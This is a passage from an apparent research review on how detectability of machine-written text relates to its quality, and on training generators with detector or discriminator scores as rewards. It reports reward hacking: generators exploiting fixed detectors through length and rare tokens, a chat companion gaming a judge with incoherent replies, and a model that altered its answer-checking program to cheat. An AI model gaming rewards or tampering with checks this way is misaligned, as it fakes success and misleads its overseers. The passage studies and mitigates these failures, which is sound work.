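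The improvement was mostly in how the articles sounded. Raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, a question that Zellers and colleagues say emphasises style. Raters also scored Grover's propaganda slightly lower than the human-written articles on how well it matched its headlines (2.64 against 2.85).

### What an ideal detector would measure

Good text can be easy to detect because detection depends on how often a system produces each text, not only on how good the text is. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, start from an ideal discriminator that knows the probability of every sentence y under human writing, p_H(y), and under the model, p_M(y). If half the sentences come from each source, then

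P(human | y) = p_H(y) / (p_H(y) + p_M(y))

The ideal discriminator answers "human" whenever p_H(y) is larger than p_M(y), so it needs only those two numbers. Twice its error rate, written L\*, has a simple relation to the distance between the distributions:

L\* = 1 − TV

TV = ½ Σ |p_H(y) − p_M(y)|

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

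For example, suppose people answer a question with one of four equally good replies, each 25% of the time. System A gives only two of these replies, each half the time. System B gives each of the four replies 12.5% of the time and gibberish the other half of the time. Both systems have a total variation distance of 0.5 from the human distribution, so the ideal discriminator is right 75% of the time in either case. But system A never gives a bad reply, while half of system B's replies are useless.

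Hashimoto and colleagues designed HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) to tell these cases apart. The model supplies p_M, but nobody knows p_H, so 20 crowdworkers rate how typical each sentence is. On Reddit comments, their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the logarithm of a sentence's actual frequency. A simple classifier then labels each sentence according to the 16 sentences most similar to it in typicality and model probability.

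HUSE is twice this classifier's error rate. HUSE-Q, the quality score, is twice the error rate of a classifier that uses only the human ratings. The diversity score is

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

In the example, both systems have a HUSE of 0.5. System A has a quality score of 1 and a diversity score of 0.5, and system B has the reverse.

The next table shows what happened when Hashimoto and colleagues lowered the temperature of two systems, one that summarised news stories as headlines and one that replied to Reddit comments. The last two columns convert HUSE-Q and HUSE into classification accuracy.

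| System | Temperature | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D | Accuracy, ratings only | Accuracy, ratings and model probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 71% | 74% |
| Headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 54% | 87% |
| Dialogue | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 72% | 72% |
| Dialogue | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 54% | 76% |

At the lower temperature, human ratings barely separated the two kinds of sentence, but adding the model's probabilities made them easier to separate than at the higher temperature. The GPT-2 study found the same pattern with a different decoder and different tasks. For example, a human editor wrote "NFL's Bills shake up front office", and the model produced a plainer headline about the same dismissal. Raters gave both headlines 4.3, but the human one could be identified because the model assigned it a very low probability.

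Each result is based on only 100 human and 100 machine sentences, and real detectors rarely have access to the generator's probabilities. HUSE-Q is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it falls whenever the ratings separate the two groups, even if the machine sentences are rated higher.

The distance between the distributions does limit how much quality can differ. If readers rate every text from 0 to 1, then

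|average machine rating − average human rating| ≤ TV = 2 × accuracy − 1

where accuracy is that of the ideal discriminator. If even that discriminator is right only 55% of the time, the averages can differ by at most 0.10. If it is right 92% of the time, they could differ by as much as 0.84, in either direction. Text that is truly undetectable must therefore be about as good as the human text on average, and it cannot be much better. Grover's gain of 0.23 on a scale two points wide would by itself allow an ideal discriminator to reach about 56%.

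A real detector's failure to flag a text doesn't guarantee that the text is well written. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, the detector Binoculars ranked nonsense as more human than human writing.

### Quality at the highest likelihoods

Many detectors treat high probability as a sign of machine authorship, so it matters how probability relates to quality. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth et al., 2020) measured this with GPT-2. The model wrote 30-token continuations of 20-word openings, and crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

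Ratings generally rose with the log probability of the continuation up to about −58, then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. One continuation of a passage about the Atlanta Falcons had a log probability of −14 and mostly repeated the opening. Another, at −74, was reasonable, and the least probable ones were gibberish.

Untruncated sampling almost never reaches the trap, because less than 0.5% of the model's probability lay beyond the peak. Decoders that search for the most probable text are much more likely to reach it.

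In a larger comparison with over 38,000 paired ratings, untruncated sampling produced the most diverse text, which also got the lowest ratings. Reducing diversity usually raised the ratings. At high diversity, the common decoders were about equally good, but at low diversity nucleus sampling did better than top-k, which did better than temperature sampling.

Raters preferred text generated at a temperature of 0.7 to untruncated text with the same total probability, so probability did not explain all of the difference.

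These results suggest that the relation between detectability and quality changes direction as a decoder becomes more restrictive. Untruncated GPT-2 text is less probable than human text, so mild truncation can improve it and bring its probability closer to the human level. Further truncation may still raise ratings, but it makes the text more predictable than human writing and so easier to detect. After ratings peak, more truncation makes the text both worse and easier to detect.

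It is less clear how close the peak lies to ordinary human writing. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose that good text carries about as much information, measured as negative log probability, as human language does on average. They found preliminary support in ratings of human and machine text from several tasks. If they are right, good text is about as predictable overall as human writing, but a detector could still recognise machine text with the right average by its choice of words.

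### Predicted preference as a detection cue

Developers train chat models to produce text that people prefer. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) tested whether this makes the models' text easier to detect, using a reward model, which learns from people's choices between responses to predict which one they would prefer. Without any training for detection, the reward model distinguished GPT-4's stories from human stories with an AUROC of 0.93 by scoring GPT-4's higher, compared with 0.86 for likelihood. In this test, text with higher predicted quality was more detectable.

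The finding depends on the reward model and the texts. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, tested the same reward model on text from four older chat models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.73 in their three main tests. Two other reward models, both competitive at predicting human preferences, scored between 0.45 and 0.51, about the same as guessing.

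Liu and colleagues had much more success with a score that compares a chat model with the base model it came from:

score = log p_chat(y) − log p_base(y)

This score reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 in the same tests when computed with two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. It is called an implicit reward because, under certain assumptions, it recovers the reward that the chat model learned to maximise. In practice, it rises with anything that chat training made more likely, including clearer explanations and words such as "delve". Since good predictors of preference failed where this score succeeded, the habits that come with chat training may identify machine-generated text more reliably than any improvement in its quality.

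### Literary imitation and reader preference

The best evidence that detectability and quality can change together comes from fiction and literary non-fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had human writers and language models imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The 28 writers came from leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing.

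In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages as the writers. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the works of each of 30 living authors. The MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of human and machine excerpts without knowing their source, and no writer judged their own work.

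The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the machine excerpt. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios. The last row gives the share of machine excerpts that the commercial detector Pangram flagged.

| Measure | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| MFA readers, fidelity to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
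| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, fidelity to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| Flagged by Pangram | 97% | 3% |

Fine-tuning made the text much harder to detect, and both groups of readers liked it more. MFA readers, who had preferred the human writing, now preferred the fine-tuned text. Pangram flagged none of the human excerpts, so its failure to detect the fine-tuned text does not mean it was inaccurate in general.

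Detectors' scores are linked to trained readers' choices partly because both depend on some of the same features. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that before fine-tuning, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the association between Pangram's score and MFA readers' choices, which leaves most of it unexplained. After fine-tuning, the figure was 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

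They also report that among MFA readers, a higher Pangram score strongly predicted rejection of a prompted excerpt, with a coefficient of −2.01 for writing quality. This adds little to what the table shows, because Pangram flagged nearly all the prompted excerpts and none of the human ones, so its score was almost a label for the source. The coefficient is close to the logarithm of the odds ratio for choosing machine over human text, which is −2.04. It mostly reflects MFA readers' preference for human writing and does not establish that the more detectable machine excerpts were worse than the less detectable ones.

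Fine-tuning also changed many features of the writing at once, so lower detectability may not have caused the higher ratings. The two conditions covered different sets of authors and models, and the fine-tuned condition had only 30 machine excerpts.

General readers judged the prompted text better than trained writers' work, even though Pangram detected almost all of the prompted text. These readers agreed little with one another. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found in five public datasets that machine-written stories do well when their features match what a particular group of readers likes. Different audiences may therefore disagree about whether a detectable habit is a fault or a strength.

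### When the two should agree

When readers dislike a feature that marks a text as machine-generated, removing it should make the text both better and harder to detect, provided that the human texts used for comparison are good. Such features include the incoherence caused by untruncated sampling, the repetition produced by searching for the most probable text and, for trained literary readers, clichés.

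Detectability should not indicate low quality when readers cannot perceive the feature that gives the text away, or do not mind it. A slightly high rate of pronouns does not make a text worse to read, and a system can be detectable because it never uses some good phrasings, even if every text it writes is fine. Detectability should also not indicate low quality when machine text differs from human text by being better, as raters judged Grover's propaganda to be. Making such text less detectable could make it worse.

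The clearest case is formatting, where Voznyuk and Grabovoy reversed many of a detector's decisions without changing a single word.

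## Detector scores as a training reward for generators

A generator rewarded by such a detector during training could raise its reward by adding line breaks, without writing any better. Whether this happens depends on what the detector measures and whether it keeps learning.

A generator trained on a detector's score usually learns by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. The generator writes several texts for a prompt, and the detector, also called the discriminator, scores them. Training then makes the tokens of above-average texts more probable and those of below-average texts less probable. Researchers use reinforcement learning because the generator picks discrete tokens, which prevents them from directly calculating how a small change to the generator would change the score. When the detector also keeps training on the generator's latest output, the two form a generative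 adversarial network (GAN).

### What the best discriminator rewards

Let h(x) be the probability that a human writes text x, and g(x) the probability that the generator writes it. The discriminator sees equal numbers of human and machine texts and outputs D(x), its probability that x is human. Training maximises the average log probability of the correct label. The part of that average that depends on one text x is proportional to

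h(x) log D(x) + g(x) log(1 − D(x))

The maximum lies where h(x)/D(x) = g(x)/(1 − D(x)), which gives the ideal discriminator that Hashimoto and colleagues start from:

D(x) = h(x) / (h(x) + g(x))

log-odds = log [D(x) / (1 − D(x))] = log h(x) − log g(x)

A text that people write four times as often as the generator does has D = 0.8 and log-odds of 1.39. Neither value measures quality, so a dull text gets a high reward if people write it much more often than the generator does, and a brilliant one gets a negative reward if the generator writes it more often.

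No real discriminator knows h(x) and g(x) for every text. Suppose it sees only some feature φ(x), such as the word counts. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, derive the best discriminator for this case too. It has the same form, with h(φ) and g(φ) as the total probabilities of all texts that share a feature value:

log-odds = log h(φ) − log g(φ)

All texts with the same φ therefore earn the same reward, regardless of quality. If φ is the word counts, a clear paragraph and the same words in random order get the same score.

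### A fixed detector and the tail

For an illustration, let φ be the number of tail tokens in a 100-token passage. Suppose tail tokens make up 12% of human text and 5% of machine text, and treat the tokens as independent. A passage with k tail tokens then scores

score(k) = k ln(0.12/0.05) + (100 − k) ln(0.88/0.95)

Replacing one ordinary token with a tail token always adds 0.95 to the score. A typical machine passage, with 5 tail tokens, scores −2.9, and a typical human passage, with 12, scores +3.8. A passage with 30 tail tokens, which would be close to gibberish, scores +20.9, and one containing only tail tokens scores +87.5. A generator trained on this score would therefore earn the most reward by using far more tail tokens than human writers do.

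Under these assumptions, about one human passage in a million contains exactly 30 tail tokens, and the same count is about a billion times rarer in machine text. The detector's score correctly matches that ratio. Such passages are so rare in ordinary detection that the detector's behaviour on them hardly affects its accuracy, but training a generator on the score makes them common. Binoculars similarly ranked nonsensical text as more human than human writing.

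Nicks and colleagues (2024) found, as their title puts it, that *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*.

The incentive to add tail tokens also depends on whether the reward is the log-odds or the probability D. With D, the rewards for the three passages are 0.05, 0.98 and almost exactly 1. Going from 5 tail tokens to 12 therefore raises the reward by 0.93, while going from 12 to 30 raises it by only 0.02. Damani and colleagues use D partly because it has an upper limit. However, GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in most of the recent experiments, normally divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can magnify a difference of 0.02 when all the texts in a group score near 1. Damani and colleagues omit that step.

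### When the discriminator keeps learning

A GAN addresses this problem by continuing to train the discriminator on the generator's output. Once the generator starts to produce passages with 30 tail tokens, the discriminator learns to classify them as machine-generated. The table extends the example to discriminators trained against other generators, with the human share still at 12%.

| Machine text used in training | Score, 5 tail tokens | Score, 12 tail tokens | Score, 30 tail tokens |
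|---|---|---|---|
| 5% tail tokens | −2.9 | +3.8 | +20.9 |
| 30% tail tokens | +17.2 | +9.1 | −11.5 |
| Equal mixture of the two | −2.2 | +4.5 | −10.8 |
| 12% tail tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second discriminator gives a low score to the passage with too many tail tokens. But it gives its highest score of the three to the passage with too few, so the generator may go back to producing too few. A discriminator trained on both kinds of machine text gives its highest score to the human-like passage, provided it is flexible enough to score a middle value above both extremes. Logistic regression on the count alone could not do this, because its score can only rise or only fall as the count increases.

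In the last row, the generator matches the human share and every passage scores zero. The same holds for whole texts. Averaged over the generator's own output, the log-odds reward is

Σ g(x) [log h(x) − log g(x)] = −KL(g‖h)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The highest possible average reward is therefore zero, and the generator reaches it only by writing every text exactly as often as people do. If the discriminator sees the whole text and is optimal after every update, overshooting cannot increase the reward for long.

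Real discriminators meet neither condition. A discriminator that uses only φ can at most force g(φ) to equal h(φ). A generator could match the human share of tail tokens but place them at random, and this discriminator would score its passages the same as human ones.

A discriminator that learns too slowly causes a different problem, because it is a fixed detector between updates. A generator maximises its reward from any fixed score by writing only the highest-scoring texts. It may then switch from one pattern to another, or settle on a narrow range of texts that the discriminator is slow to detect.

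Even with an ideal discriminator, training a generator to match human text can lower its quality. Suppose 10% of human replies to some question are excellent and 90% are ordinary, and a generator writes excellent replies 40% of the time. Its excellent replies score ln(0.10/0.40), or −1.39, and its ordinary ones ln(0.90/0.60), or +0.41. Training would make this generator worse until only 10% of its replies were excellent. A discriminator can greatly improve a poor generator, but it trains the generator to match the texts labelled human, including their faults. Developers can raise the target by choosing better examples, though the reward still falls for any kind of text that is more common in the generator's output than in the examples.

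### What a dialogue discriminator noticed

Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, examined what a discriminator would reward without training a generator on its scores. They trained the discriminator to tell human replies from those of a fixed generator, given the original message. The generator was a model like the one behind Smart Reply, Google's feature for suggesting short email replies. The discriminator was right 62.5% of the time.

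They then sampled 100 replies to each of 100 emails and ranked them by the discriminator's score. The discriminator strongly favoured longer replies, even incoherent ones, because the generator's replies were too short. Among replies of equal length, its ranking had almost no correlation with the generator's probabilities (−0.02). It favoured less common wording, such as "Ya" over "Yes", and its top replies never included "Thank you", which the generator used too often.

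Both cues correspond to real weaknesses of the generator that engineers already knew about. But a reward for length encourages longer replies, whether or not they make sense, and "Ya" is not a better answer than "Yes". Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that a model that fooled the discriminator more often would also do better with human raters. They also noticed that searching for probable replies usually gives the best results in practice but makes the replies easier for the discriminator to recognise.

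The same year, Bruni and Fernández compared a discriminator's judgments with people's, according to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019). People labelled 900 dialogue passages as real or generated, and their agreement with the discriminator was very low.

A generator may also fool a discriminator only because the discriminator is weak. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) points out that a discriminator that assigns labels at random is wrong half the time, the same error rate expected when a generator's text is indistinguishable from human text. The paper therefore also tests the discriminator on tasks where the correct error rate is known, and reports the average deviation from it.

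### GANs against ordinary language models

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers proposed many GANs for text and reported that they produced better samples than ordinary language models. Most of the researchers hoped to avoid exposure bias, since a GAN's generator learns from its own output. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) argued that the comparisons were unfair because they measured quality and ignored diversity.

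One standard test used artificial data from a small network whose probabilities are known, so researchers could measure how improbable each generated sequence was under that network. The table gives the average negative log probability, where lower is better. "Likelihood" means an ordinary language model trained to predict the next token.

| Model | Negative log probability |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
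| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL-GAN | 6.91 |
| Likelihood, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At temperature 1, all four GANs beat the ordinary model. Lowering the ordinary model's temperature, which needs no training, was enough for it to beat all four. The best score belongs to a model that writes practically the same sequence every time, so the measure is of little use on its own.

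Caccia and colleagues therefore generated text at a range of temperatures and compared quality at equal diversity. The ordinary model did better than every reinforcement-learning GAN they tried, at every level of diversity. On news text at a temperature of 0.8, for example, its output's overlap with human text, measured by BLEU on five-word sequences, was 0.32, against 0.27 for LeakGAN. Its sentences were also more varied, overlapping less with one another (0.41 against 0.51). Cooperative training, a rival method that does not use reinforcement learning, tied with it on the artificial data. They acknowledge that BLEU is a crude measure of quality. When they matched the ordinary model's BLEU score to that of real news, its sentences still made little sense.

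The comparison gave the GANs an advantage. Caccia and colleagues built their own GAN from the best ideas in earlier papers and ran 300 trials to tune it, six times as many as for the ordinary model. The most successful GANs had a lot of ordinary pretraining and the smallest learning rate, so training against the discriminator had changed them least.

They also tracked the generator's entropy and found that it dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Lowering the temperature would thus have given much of the same apparent gain in quality. An ideal discriminator would have penalised the loss of variety, since g(x) is high for a text that the generator repeats too often. These discriminators evidently did not penalise it enough, and many of the published programs collapsed to a few outputs when Caccia and colleagues ran them.

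Later work narrowed the gap. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) describes ScratchGAN, which is trained without ordinary pretraining, using large batches, rewards throughout the text instead of only at the end, and limits on how sharply the discriminator can respond. Its sentences were more internally consistent than those of earlier GANs, but less so than an ordinary language model's. It did slightly better than the ordinary model across temperatures on a measure that compares whole collections of sentences, but the ordinary model's text appeared more diverse on another measure. Caccia and colleagues cite the same paper as confirmation that ordinary training works better, so the result is best read as close to a tie.

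*ColdGANs* (2020) changes how the generator samples during training. Untruncated sampling often draws poor texts, which the discriminator can reject without giving the generator much useful feedback. ColdGANs instead favor texts to which the generator assigns high probability. Importance sampling corrects for this change by weighting each text by the ratio of its probability under the generator to its probability under the modified sampler. The paper reports that the method improves on ordinary training, with and without a prompt, and also works with nucleus sampling.

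The correction's weights cannot make up for a token that the sampler gives zero probability, because the token never appears. A generator that explored only by nucleus sampling would get no reward signal for the missing tail of tokens outside the nucleus, so it could not learn from the discriminator which of them people use.

*TextGAIL* (2020) gives the generator a single reward for each complete text, so a low score does not show which of several hundred tokens caused it. To make learning easier, the method also gives the generator human-written texts to imitate. These provide information about good writing that does not depend on which cues the discriminator has found.

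### An accurate judge that made a bad reward

A discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works as a reward. The clearest evidence comes from *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which trained a chat companion partly on a reward for sounding human. The reward was 1 if a judge labelled a reply human and 0 if the judge labelled it machine-written.

The researchers first used existing chat models as judges. The reward kept rising while the replies became strange. In one example, a passage about "secular morality" ends in a string of "you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it human with a confidence of 95, and its output cited the loss of control at the end as a sign of real emotion. The researchers collected such replies as a difficult test for later judges. They then trained two judges of their own, one that saw only the reply and one that also saw the preceding conversation.

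| Judge | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, difficult test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained judge, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, reply and conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The reply-only judge had the best figures, but the chat model severely exploited it when it was used as a reward. The model learned to write replies that were phrased naturally but did not necessarily make sense in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues considered only the judge that was given the conversation usable, although it had failed most of the difficult test.

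The formula for φ predicts this result. If the judge is given only the reply, a natural phrase gets the same reward whether or not it answers the user. The difficult test could not reveal the problem because it contained tricks that had worked on earlier judges, and training against a new judge produces new tricks. However, the report describes the exploitation without counting how often it occurred, and the companion's training also included a reward for empathy.

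The same team also trained a conventional reward model on people's preferences, and it failed in the same way. It reached 98% accuracy on its test set, but during reinforcement learning the chat model's replies grew until they hit the length limit. The preferred replies in the training data had usually been longer, and the reward model had learned to favour length itself.

### Adversarial distillation

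The largest recent experiments replace the human texts with texts from a stronger model. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a large teacher. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters as students. The discriminator receives a teacher's and a student's response to the same prompt and minimises

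loss = −log σ(D(teacher) − D(student))

where σ squeezes the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The student's reward is D(student).

With a frozen discriminator, the student began to exploit the reward after about 300 training steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. This comparison is the best direct evidence that updating a discriminator prevents the runaway exploitation in the tail-token example.

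It did not remove the bias towards length. The table gives the average number of tokens per response for the 14-billion-parameter student on four sets of prompts. "Imitation" is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses.

| Prompts | Teacher | Student before | After imitation | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 329 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Dolly | 149 | 202 | 151 | 263 |
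| SelfInst | 189 | 252 | 200 | 284 |
| Vicuna | 379 | 475 | 403 | 500 |

After adversarial training, the student's responses were 32% to 77% longer than the teacher's. Chi and colleagues say that the method keeps the student's original response lengths, which is roughly true for the last two rows, but responses grew by 36% on LMSYS, the source of the training prompts. Length is about the easiest cue for telling the student from the teacher, so an ideal discriminator would have prevented this growth. The researchers chose which version of each student to report by its GPT-4o score, considering only versions with acceptable response lengths, so other versions may have produced even longer responses.

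Adversarial training raised GPT-4o's average rating of the same student on LMSYS from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 after imitation and 51.7 for the teacher. An automatic judge may favour long answers, but human raters also preferred the adversarially trained students. With few exceptions, they chose these students in more than half of the comparisons and the alternatives in less than 30%. The imitation students scored lower even though they copied more of the teacher's exact word sequences, so the adversarially trained students had learned more than phrasing from the discriminator.

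In other tests, the student scored lower when it and the discriminator were poorly matched. When the discriminator started without warm-up training, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly worse than imitation, instead of 50.8. When the student started without a warm-up, the discriminator could tell its output from the teacher's too easily, and the score was 49.7. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 with a discriminator of its own size and 47.8 with one more than twice as large.

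Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, address discriminator forgetting. They prove that the best score under this loss is again the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, up to a constant. The reward therefore changes whenever the student does. In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The reward for A exceeds that for B by ln 16, or 2.77. If half of the student responses come from earlier versions that gave A and B equally often, the gap shrinks to 2.01, so the reward still favours A but depends less on the current student.

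Their method fills half of each discriminator batch with such earlier responses, much like the mixture row in the tail-token table. The student still learns only from its newest output. Across two students, three automatic judges and four sets of prompts, their method scored higher than the original in all 24 comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average.

In one run of 748 updates, the original discriminator's accuracy on the student's newest responses fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41%. With earlier responses in the mixture, accuracy fell below 50% once. These dips suggest that the student sometimes changed faster than the discriminator could adapt. But the original discriminator's accuracy averaged 89%, so it could usually tell student from teacher easily. The students improved without coming close to matching the teacher's distribution. Ma and colleagues did not measure whether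 the students exploited length or any other shallow cue.

Researchers often monitor such training by tracking the discriminator's accuracy. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) trains a fast model, which fills in many tokens at once, to imitate a slower one, and reports that the discriminator's accuracy never saturated. This suggests that the reward remained informative, but accuracy doesn't show which cues the discriminator relied on.

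A collapse in accuracy is just as hard to interpret. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trained a writing model together with a second model that produced the scoring criteria, rewarding the second for criteria that separated expert human writing from the first model's text. The criteria eventually stopped separating the two, which could mean either that the writing model had caught up with the experts or that the criteria no longer measured anything useful. The paper also found that existing automatic judges underrate expert human writing relative to fluent machine prose, so a model trained on their scores would learn to write worse.

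Training can also reward bad text without a learned discriminator. In the more common form of distillation, the reward comes directly from the teacher's token probabilities. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sorted a student's responses into ten groups by how strongly this reward favoured them. In one setting, the top group was more often correct. In another, almost none of the top group's answers were correct, and many were long and mechanically repetitive. Repetition is easy to predict once it starts, so even a strong teacher may give it high probability. Training recovered when the researchers excluded the faulty responses.

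### Choosing what the discriminator sees

The most careful attempt to control shallow cues is VARL, the method that Damani and colleagues propose. It combines a discriminator with a verifier, a separate check on whether the output does its job:

reward = (1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × D(φ(x))

The reward is the product of the two parts, so an output that fails the check gets a reward of zero, however human it looks. The researchers also choose φ themselves, so that the discriminator compares only the properties they want the generator to copy.

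Their story-writing experiment tested that choice. When the discriminator read the full text of each story, it relied heavily on length. The generator responded by changing the length of its stories, the discriminator adjusted, and lengths swung widely during training. This is the same back-and-forth as in the tail-token example, but in a real system. When the discriminator instead read short descriptions of plot, style and tone written by another model, training was steadier and the verifier's reward was higher. The verifier here was a language model that compared each story with a human one.

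A summary hides clumsy sentences as well as length and formatting. Two stories with the same summary get the same score from the discriminator, so only the verifier can reward good prose. The results are consistent with this. A new judge, GPT-5.5, chose VARL's stories over human ones 22% of the time, up from 2% before training. Training with the discriminator alone barely improved on the starting point. Using only the verifier gave slightly better results than VARL, but more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten.

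The discriminator therefore helped most by preventing the generator from overusing features that the judge rewarded. To check this, Damani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 15 features of each story, such as genre and pacing, and compared their frequencies with those in human stories. Training with VARL came much closer to the human frequencies than training on the verifier alone. This is a better test for exploited cues than most studies attempt, though it can detect only cues that appear among the 15 features.

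VARL needed several other safeguards:

- Half of each discriminator batch came from recent output and half from a random sample of everything the generator had written so far.
- The discriminator stopped updating whenever its accuracy on the latest output reached 80%, so that it did not become too strong for the generator to learn from.
- It trained only on outputs that had passed the verifier, so it could not succeed merely by spotting obvious failures.

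Even so, Damani and colleagues say that they reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

In an arithmetic task, an updated discriminator caught exploitation as it developed. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could also pass by altering the program that checked its answer. When trained on the check alone, it soon learned to cheat, and its cheating rate stayed above 96% even with strong penalties for drifting from its starting point. With VARL, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, probably because the discriminator learned to recognise it once it became common.

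The example texts came from another model, and about 10% of them contained cheating. A generator that matched them exactly would have kept cheating at about that rate, so an imperfect match was better in this case.

Bug fixing shows the difference between resemblance to human work and quality most clearly, because a program either passes its tests or fails. The discriminator compared the model's corrected programs with human corrections. Training with the discriminator alone led the model to make small, local edits, as people do, but did not increase the share of programs that worked. Adding the tests to the training kept the edits small and raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. Training on the tests alone also improved accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the whole program despite instructions not to.
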